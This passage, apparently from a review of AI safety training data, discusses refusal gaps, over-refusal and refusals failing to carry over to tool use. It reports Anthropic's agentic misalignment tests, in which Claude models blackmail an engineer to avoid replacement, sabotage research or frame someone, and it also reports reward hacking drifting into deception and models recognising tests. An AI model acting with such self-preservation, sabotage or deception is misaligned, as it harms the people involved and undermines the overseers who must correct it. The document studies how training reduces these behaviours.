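Training data built from a complete list of harms can still have gaps. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, found such a gap while training a model to refuse political persuasion. The training was meant for deployments such as a civics tutor, which should explain an election but might have to refuse to write propaganda about it. Standard taxonomies don't make this distinction. For example, the taxonomy for LlamaGuard-3, a model that flags unsafe content, covers elections only as false information about how they work. Before the new training, Qwen3-8B refused 9.5% of the team's harmful political requests.

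The team generated requests from a hierarchy of topics, subtopics and imagined users, then had Qwen write its own refusals, with an added instruction telling it to refuse. Sometimes it answered anyway. A second model, WildGuard, checked each response, and the pipeline dropped any prompt without an accepted refusal. If $H$ is the set of harmful prompts and $f^{-1}(\text{Ref})$ is the set for which the pipeline obtained a verified refusal, the dropped prompts are

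$$D = H \setminus f^{-1}(\text{Ref}).$$

In the version that the team audited, $H$ contained 40,293 prompts and $D$ contained 8,009, or 19.88%. $D$ is probably not a random sample of $H$. A prompt that Qwen answers even when told to refuse may be the kind that needs refusal training. If a developer generates 100 requests for deceptive eviction letters and the model writes 90 of the letters despite the instruction to refuse, only ten examples remain, although the category is still on the developer's list.

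López-Ávila and colleagues tried two main ways to fill in missing refusals. One was to retry each failed prompt, with stronger instructions if necessary, which left only 79 prompts (0.20%) without a refusal. The other was to reuse a general refusal from a different prompt, which takes less compute but doesn't address the particular request.

After training on data from the first repair, Qwen refused 84.8% of the harmful political requests, up from 9.5%. The increase shows that the refusal training worked, but not how much the recovered prompts contributed. The team doesn't claim that any strategy is best, and its other results differ by model. With general harmless requests added to the data, Qwen refused more after training on retried refusals (84.2%) than on borrowed ones (79.5%), while a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 refused more after training on borrowed refusals (79.2%)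 than on retried ones (54.4%). None of the test sets isolates the prompts that a single attempt would have dropped, where a repair should matter most.

The training that raised Qwen's refusals of political requests to 84.8% also raised its refusals of XSTest's harmless questions from 2% to 74%. To correct this, the team created pairs of requests on the same subject, one harmless and one harmful. In one pair, the harmless request asks what role the Australian Border Force played in the country's 2020 refugee policy, and the harmful one asks the model to argue that the force's actions were malicious and deserve condemnation. Whether a model should refuse the second request is debatable, and the team says the boundary is a choice for each deployment.

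Adding about 5,000 of the harmless requests to the training data had these effects on 1,539 new pairs:

| Model and source of refusals | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, single attempt | 91.9% → 87.7% | 32.9% → 4.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, borrowed refusals | 90.6% → 87.8% | 53.0% → 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, borrowed refusals | 85.3% → 81.0% | 82.0% → 28.7% |

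This is good evidence for the idea behind the two landlords. Models trained without the harmless requests refused many of them, and adding examples fixed most of the problem with a small downside. Repeating some of the training with a different random seed changed refusals of these requests by at most 6.5 points, so chance can't explain the improvement.

The pairs aren't perfect, because a model wrote them. One of the paper's two examples asks about a 2019 military coup in Pakistan, which never happened. The training and test pairs also come from the same generator, so the improvement might be smaller on requests that people write.

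López-Ávila and colleagues also wrote 11,955 harmless requests with dangerous-sounding words, in 18 types. Adding them reduced over-refusal on XSTest, but the 18 types include all ten that XSTest uses, so the result is weak evidence about harmless requests of other types. Refusals on XSTest also fell, from 15.2% to 5.2%, when the team replaced another model's answers to general harmless requests with Qwen's own, although the requests were nearly identical.

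### Choosing safety data by its features

Wider coverage of harms might also let developers use less safety data. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, tested this with a sparse autoencoder, the tool that describes a model's activations as a few features per text. They first looked for features that are active more often in safety data than in general instructions. If $p_j^{\text{safe}}$ and $p_j^{\text{gen}}$ are the shares of prompts in each dataset that activate feature $j$, its score is essentially

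$$\text{score}(j) = \log\frac{p_j^{\text{safe}}}{1-p_j^{\text{safe}}} - \log\frac{p_j^{\text{gen}}}{1-p_j^{\text{gen}}}.$$

Features with a positive score count as safety-related, and rare features can score highly. One that appears in 1 in 1,000 safety prompts and 1 in 100,000 general ones scores 4.6, while one that appears in half the safety prompts and a tenth of the general ones scores 2.2. The method then repeatedly picks the prompt that adds the most new safety features per word. Without dividing by length, it would favour long prompts.

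To test the selection method, the team compared it with others, using each to pick 1,200 prompts from TRIDENT-Core, a large synthetic safety dataset. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on each selection, starting from a version that had learned to follow instructions but had no safety training. Across six sets of harmful requests, the model gave unsafe answers an average of 8.9% of the time after training on the broad selection and 13.1% after training on a random one.

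Coverage may not be the whole reason. A selection that minimised coverage gave 13.2% unsafe answers, almost the same as random choice. The comparison also reports only unsafe answers, so a model that had become more likely to refuse any request would look better.

The final dataset has 1,200 harmful requests and 1,200 harmless ones that look harmful. These are average rates over the team's safety and over-refusal tests:

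| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B: unsafe answers | Llama 3.1 8B: over-refusal | Qwen3.5 9B: unsafe answers | Qwen3.5 9B: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team's 2,400 examples | 4.4% | 27.7% | 9.7% | 15.9% |
| 2,400 random examples from TRIDENT-Edge | 2.3% | 52.0% | 5.1% | 35.4% |
| All 262,000 WildJailbreak examples | 10.8% | 28.5% | 10.1% | 28.5% |

The new dataset gives a better balance between unsafe answers and over-refusal than either alternative. Most of its advantage over TRIDENT-Edge probably comes from including harmless requests, which TRIDENT-Edge lacks. When Li and colleagues trained Llama on only 2,400 of their selected harmful requests, it gave unsafe answers 2.1% of the time and over-refused 56.5% of the time, which is no better overall than training on 2,400 random examples from TRIDENT-Edge. Unsafe answers were already rare, so a better selection had little room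 to reduce them further.

The harmless half had a clearer effect. After training on 1,200 harmful examples, Llama refused 12.0% of harmless requests in the team's validation data. Adding 1,200 harmless examples reduced this to 1.4%, while unsafe answers rose only from 0.85% to 1.1%.

Even so, the kind of harmless request used in training matters. The team wrote its harmless examples with a method modelled on FalseReject, and its version of Llama refused only 10.5% of FalseReject's test requests, compared with 48.7% for the version trained on WildJailbreak. On XSTest, the team's version had the higher refusal rate, at 34.8% compared with 6.4%.

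### Whether refusal extends to unlisted harms

An incomplete list of harms would matter less if a model that learned to refuse some harms also refused others. Studies of models' internals suggest that this could happen. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that models produce harmful answers through a mechanism shared across types of harm. The researchers identified parts of a model using one category of harmful request, removed them, and tested the model on another category, excluding requests that belonged to both. But this doesn't guarantee that refusal also works the same way across types of harm, and the paper measures generation and refusal separately.

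*The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) finds both a general signal for harm and signals specific to particular categories. The category-specific signals can also trigger refusal, though how well they work varies between models. Training on one harm might therefore strengthen the general signal and help with others, but some of what the model learns could apply only to that category. The study covers three models of similar size.

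*Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) proposes a method that chooses which tokens a model should learn from, so that further training doesn't undo its safety. The method uses a reference model trained on harmful examples. The researchers deliberately left privacy violations out of those examples, then mixed harmful privacy material into the data that the method had to screen. The resulting model stayed much safer than one trained without screening. This shows that a method for detecting harmful text can extend to a category missing from its examples, although detecting harmful text is a different ability from refusing, if a related one.

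FalseReject reports that Llama 3 8B, after training on 12,000 reasoning examples, responded safely to only 17% of the harmful requests in the AdvBench benchmark. Adding 1,300 FalseReject examples raised this to 100%, even though the requests in those examples were all harmless. However, the answers discuss risks, and the examples cover the 44 categories from SORRY-Bench. Xie and colleagues built those categories partly from AdvBench, so AdvBench doesn't really test harms outside them.

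*Safety for Whom?* comes closer to testing unlisted harms, because its refusal data concern only politics. The table shows how Qwen3-8B then responded to three benchmarks of general harms and to XSTest's harmless questions. The last row gives published results for ThinkSafe, an earlier method that trained the same model on a broad range of harms:

| Refusal training | Unsafe answers to general harms | Harmless questions refused |
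|---|---|---|
| None added | 26.3% | 2.0% |
| Political harms | 0.1% | 74.0% |
| Political harms, plus general harmless requests | 18.5% | 13.2% |
| Broad range of harms (ThinkSafe) | 5.6% | 1.2% |

The model in the second row refuses three quarters of harmless questions, so its nearly perfect result on harmful ones is weak evidence of transfer. In the third row, over-refusal is much lower, and most of the apparent benefit disappears. ThinkSafe did better on both measures, which suggests that training on examples of a harm works better than relying on transfer from another harm. The runs also differ in length and other details, so the table can't show exactly how much better it works.

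Other evidence also suggests that transfer is incomplete. Qwen3-8B, as originally trained, refused few requests for political persuasion, and the models in AIR-Bench refused hate speech about some groups much more often than about others. Developers may have intended some of this behavior, especially for politics. They seem less likely to have wanted a model to refuse hate speech about age but write it about gender.

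In AutoSkill's safety experiment, a varied set of adversarial examples led to more refusals than a randomly chosen set, which also fits the view that variety in refusal data helps. However, the training experiments here use small models, the newest of which is Qwen3.5 9B. A larger model might recognise the deceptive eviction letter as fraud without having seen a similar one. A developer would also have to ask it for the honest letter to find out whether it had learned the right distinction.

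## Safety training on chats and behaviour with tools

Nearly all the refusals described so far were written answers. Many assistants can now also act by calling tools, which are functions that send an email, fetch a web page or place an order. The landlord who wants to scare his tenant into leaving by Friday could ask such an assistant to write and send the deceptive letter.

If the developer's safety examples were mostly chats, the model has practised refusing to write harmful text but has had little practice refraining from harmful actions. A harm taxonomy can miss this gap because the examples lack a kind of situation rather than a topic or a skill. For example, writing a deceptive letter and sending one both count as deception, so examples of writing alone can make that category look covered.

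### Refusing in words but not in actions

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured how often a refusal in chat carries over to tool use. They wrote matched versions of harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law for a plain chat and for an assistant with tools, such as a tool that changes a student's grade. They then used fixed rules to check each tool call for forbidden actions, such as asking for protected health data.

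The five open models refused between 44% and 76% of the harmful requests in chat. Of the requests a model refused in chat, 10% to 52% led to a forbidden tool call in the ordinary version with tools. The model with the 10% rate seldom called tools at all, so its low rate isn't a sign of better judgement. Safety reminders in the system prompt helped some models much more than others. Compared with a neutral prompt, they lowered the rate from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B and from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B. Some of the mismatch may come from wording, because the versions with tools ask for particular tools by name and the chat versions don't mention any. *Mind the GAP* (2026) reports the same mismatch in six frontier models.

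*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) measures refusals at each step between conversation and action. All eight models refused less by the time they had a tool and an instruction to use it. Framing the model as an agent had no consistent effect by itself, but giving it access to a tool accounted for 35% to 88% of the total drop. When the prompt did not include the instruction to emit tool calls, access still accounted for 23% to 62%. So the presence of a tool alone seems to move a model somewhat away from the situations in which it learned to refuse.

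Training on written refusals can still reduce harmful tool use. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, gave seven open models harmful requests, each with a web address and a tool for fetching the page. About a third of the time that a model fetched the page, it also wrote a refusal in the same turn. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on examples without tools: 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with answers. In three models, fetching for harmful requests fell by 20, 55 and 62 percentage points, while the models still fetched the page for about 95% or more of the harmless requests.

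The training damaged ordinary tool use in the other four models, two of which stopped fetching pages even for harmless requests. Nawal and colleagues ran the training once per model and treat the experiment as a pilot. Fetching a page is also a mild action compared with sending money or a threatening letter.

### Where the blackmail came from

The most closely studied case of this gap involves Anthropic's Claude models and a test called agentic misalignment. The model plays an assistant at a fictional company, with access to its emails. The emails imply that the company will soon replace the model and that the engineer in charge of the replacement is having an affair, according to Anthropic documentation quoted in Willison's *Agentic Misalignment*. The model can accept being replaced or threaten to reveal the affair. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports a blackmail rate of up to 96%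 for Claude Opus 4. Two related tests give the model a chance to sabotage research or to frame someone for a crime. Researchers call such tests honeypots because they tempt the model to misbehave.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a longer account of the same work, considers two possible causes of the behaviour. Later training might have encouraged it by rewarding the wrong things, or it might have come from pretraining, with later training doing too little to discourage it. The team thinks the second is largely responsible. The vast majority of Claude 4's alignment data were chats in which the model used no tools.

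On this account, a model falls back on pretraining when safety training hasn't covered a situation. The emails about the affair read like the opening of a thriller, so the model acts as an AI in a thriller would. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged cancer research more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Safety training seems to have tied good conduct partly to a character called Claude, and the story drew the model away from that character.

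Kutasov and colleagues also trained a smaller model further on tasks meant to make it harmless, using reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses. The model's misbehaviour fell slightly and soon levelled off, so this training did not cause it. However, the run left out most of the training that makes a model capable, such as coding, so it provides little evidence about whether that training contributed.

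Safety training on chats may leave a model misbehaving when it uses tools. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an Anthropic study from November 2025 in which a model received hints about how to cheat its reward and then trained in real programming environments. Models that learn to cheat in this way can drift into deception and sabotage. Safety training on chat-like prompts produced good behaviour in chats, but the model still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where it acts through tools. The misbehaviour in this study began with the programming tasks, not with pretraining, but the narrow safety training failed in much the same way.

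### Examples close to the test

One remedy is to add the missing situations to the training data. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way of reaching it. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not act unethically. The model's average rate of misbehaviour on the three honeypots fell only from 22% to 15%, even though the training scenarios closely resembled the tests.

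The team then generated new responses with an extra instruction, for instance to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to oppose deception, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant still made the right choice, but it was more likely to discuss why. In one transcript without the instruction, it compares the merits of two systems at length, then declines in a couple of lines to sabotage the rival one. In one with the instruction, it reasons that changing performance data would falsify records, and plans to object openly to the unfair measure the company is using.

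These responses brought the rate down to about 3%, and a larger set of them to about 1%:

| Data added to Claude Sonnet 4's training | Tokens | Misbehaviour on three honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Situations like the test, right choice | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
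| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

### Advice to people with dilemmas

The last row of the table, which is the most surprising, covers chats that the team calls the difficult advice dataset. In these chats, the user has the ethical problem and Claude only gives advice. In one, a security specialist for a power grid wants to let automated defences affect more of the network without a person's approval, because attackers move faster than the analysts can respond. Claude suggests automating only the defences that are easy to reverse and speeding up the approval process. It declines to name a threshold because people who know the grid should be involved in that decision.

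In these chats, the model is never at risk of being replaced and is never asked to use tools. Yet training on them worked about as well as training on 28 times as much data built to resemble the test. Kutasov and colleagues write in their introduction that the rate fell to zero, but their later comparisons imply about 1%.

Most of the effect came from the answers. Claude split its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave, into parts and invented scenarios for them. It drafted and revised the user's message, then answered it under an instruction to follow the constitution. It then reread the relevant section and rewrote the answer. Leaving out the revision of the user's message raised misbehaviour to only 2%, which could be chance. Leaving out the final rewrite raised it to 19%, barely better than adding no data. Both versions contained chats about hard dilemmas,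 so a dataset can include the right kind of request and still have very little effect.

In these experiments, the team trained Claude Sonnet 4 on data that the model itself had written, so it could already reason well about such dilemmas when it had the constitution in front of it and a chance to revise its answer. Training seems to have taught it to do so without that help. The case resembles LIMA's trouble with conversation.

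The model trained on the advice chats also had the best overall score on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers many other kinds of misbehaviour. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 more narrowly, on the scenarios resembling the test. Its blackmail rate dropped to nearly zero, but in situations far from those scenarios it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

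But the chats resemble the test more than their format suggests. The team produced them by giving Claude a summary of the behaviour that worried them, a model taking extreme action to advance its own interests, and asking which principles in the constitution were relevant. The users in the chats can reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules or evading oversight, which is roughly the temptation the model faces in the test. A developer who had never seen a model blackmail anyone would have had less reason to create this dataset. The result shows that examples can affect behaviour in a situation they don't closely match, but not that a developer can fix a gap without knowing roughly what is missing.

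### Documents, stories and unused tools

If the misbehaviour comes from pretraining, a developer can also train the model on better documents of the kind used in pretraining. Kutasov and colleagues used synthetic blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts about the constitution, along with stories about AIs that behave well, though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. A large collection of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The 19% isn't comparable with the 22% above because it covers only blackmail and comes from a different starting model.

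The improvement lasted through further training. The team gave the same reinforcement learning for harmlessness to four versions of a small model, three of which had trained on the documents. The versions that behaved better before this training still behaved better after it.

This approach still needed a taxonomy. Before writing anything, Claude listed about 100 types of document and divided them into several thousand subtypes, such as a French podcast known for doubting AI progress. Its writing had some of the sameness described earlier, and the team had to ban names such as Chen, Sarah and Emily from the documents. In the advice chats, the team had to correct simulated users who introduced themselves by name or gave far more background than a real person would.

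The most direct attempt to make the safety training look less like a chat had a smaller effect. The team added tool descriptions to training tasks in which a user makes a harmful request, and wrote longer and more varied system prompts for them. The user's message stayed the same, and the model never needed the tools. When the team mixed these tasks with the original ones, the model improved faster on the honeypots.

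Kutasov and colleagues call this reduction substantial in their introduction and "small but significant" in their results. The tools and the system prompts changed together, so it is unclear how much the tools contributed. The tools plausibly helped, since *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* reports that access to a tool is enough to lower refusals. A model trained to decline harmful requests when tools are available may be less affected by tools later.

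Adding transcripts of tool use to the training set can make a model's behaviour worse. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on several sets of such synthetic transcripts. The resulting models leaked confidential information more often in agentic misalignment scenarios than the original did. Removing the harmful actions from the worst set did not meaningfully help. Developers who add tool-use transcripts to fill this gap therefore have to test for unintended changes in the model's behaviour.

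### Rules with and without reasons

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested a related method on models from other developers. Between pretraining and fine-tuning, they trained each model on synthetic documents that discuss its model spec. The idea is that examples alone don't show a model which lesson to draw from them.

In a small experiment, researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that explain certain cheese preferences by a liking for affordable things, and another on documents that explain the same preferences by a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical chats in which the assistant expresses those preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. On subjects that weren't in the chats, the first copy preferred cheaper art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American political positions.

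For the agentic misalignment test, the documents discussed self-preservation. They explained how a fear of termination can distort judgement, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning data were single questions with answers, so they contained no long tasks or tools. These are the average rates of misbehaviour:

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the training | 68% | 54% |
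| Chats with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then chats | 5% | 7% |

With the documents, the models needed 10 to 60 times fewer chats to reach the same result, though this does not count the 41 million tokens of documents. Once Qwen3-32B had trained on enough chats with written reasoning, its misbehaviour came close to zero with or without the documents, so the test was too easy to show whether they still helped.

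Li and colleagues also compared listing more cases with explaining the reasons behind rules, since a developer with a limited budget has to choose between the two. They wrote three specs around the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another added the reasons behind each rule, and the third instead added many subrules, making it as long as the second. Models trained on either of the longer specs behaved better than those trained on the rules alone.

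Reasons did more than subrules to reduce one failure, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify a harmful action. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. Explaining a rule seems to make models less likely to reinterpret it this way, but subrules also helped, so the comparison doesn't support abandoning lists of rules.

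### The argument for listing more situations

Seth Herd, a former researcher on neural network models of the brain, argues for wider lists in *Broadening the training set for alignment*, a forum post from around the start of 2026. He compares safety training to teaching a network to recognise forks. A network that has seen forks with three, four and five tines can easily recognise a four-tined fork with a slightly different handle. A two-tined fork is harder because it is familiar except in one important respect. A wooden two-tined fork seen from below through a glass table is far from anything in the training data. Herd thinks that expecting the network to recognise this last fork is about as ambitious as training a chatbot and hoping it will behave well when running the world.

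He recommends adding high-stakes decisions to the data, such as a case where a user argues convincingly that the model should copy itself out of its developer's control to prevent a disaster. He also recommends varying details that shouldn't matter, such as the length and setting of the request, so that the model doesn't tie good conduct to them. He thinks even a small proportion of such examples might help, because the alternative is to hope that lessons from small tasks extend to completely different kinds of decisions.

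Herd also warns that broader data could fail and give false confidence. If most of a model's training rewards seeking power, and a final step teaches it to conclude that it would never seek power, a model that reasons well might decide the final step was wrong.

One person pointed out in reply that Anthropic had already tried something like this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that it made the model more likely to recognise when it was being tested. Herd conceded that the attempt had "pretty much backfired". He suspected that the examples were too few and too similar in form, so the model learned what a test looks like. He thought more varied settings should help, but he wasn't sure how much.

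Another objection is that generated examples may contain only obvious lessons from text people have already written. The advice chats partly answer this, because Claude Sonnet 4 improved a great deal by training on its own revised answers. Even obvious lessons can be useful if the model doesn't apply them by default.

A harder objection is that it's unclear what covering the space of situations would mean. One commenter asked how anyone could identify the dimensions along which to broaden the data, and Herd replied that nobody really knows. Another commenter, in a reply on *Broadening the training set for alignment*, said it is misleading to picture gaps as lakes and bays surrounded by familiar land, because a language model represents text in thousands of dimensions, and a short step in a random direction from a gap almost always leads further from the training data. If that's right, adding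 situations one at a time will never fill the space.

Kutasov and colleagues agree that nobody can list every situation in which a model might misbehave, and they prefer to teach principles. Their evidence favours combining principles with demonstrations, and their overall impression is that this works best. Training on situations close to the test worked well once the answers included reasons, and a model had to generate many different dilemmas for the advice chats.

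### How far to trust a known test

Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the agentic misalignment test. For Haiku 4.5, the score is weak evidence because Anthropic had trained it on scenarios similar to the test. Later models did not train on those scenarios, but their training data may have described the test, which got a lot of press coverage. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem by using models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the blackmail research. Those models could still have detected signs that a scenario was contrived.

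The published scenarios may also be too easy for current models. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), which proposes a way of prompting models to reason about ethics, repeats two of them. The models refused to commit the blackmail even without the new prompts, so the test could not show an improvement. The paper calls for harder, less public scenarios.

Anthropic designed the honeypots and the broader assessment, and it trained the Claude models tested on them. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and they warn that other developers may get different results. *Model Spec Midtraining* extends the evidence to Qwen and Llama, but some of the same researchers supervised it, and it uses the same family of tests.

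The honeypot results also guided the choice of training data. Kutasov and colleagues say that trying many variants of their datasets was one of the most important parts of the work. The variants that did best on the honeypots probably look a little better there than they would on other tests. Someone replying to Herd said "the whole hard part" is finding a test that is truly separate from the training.
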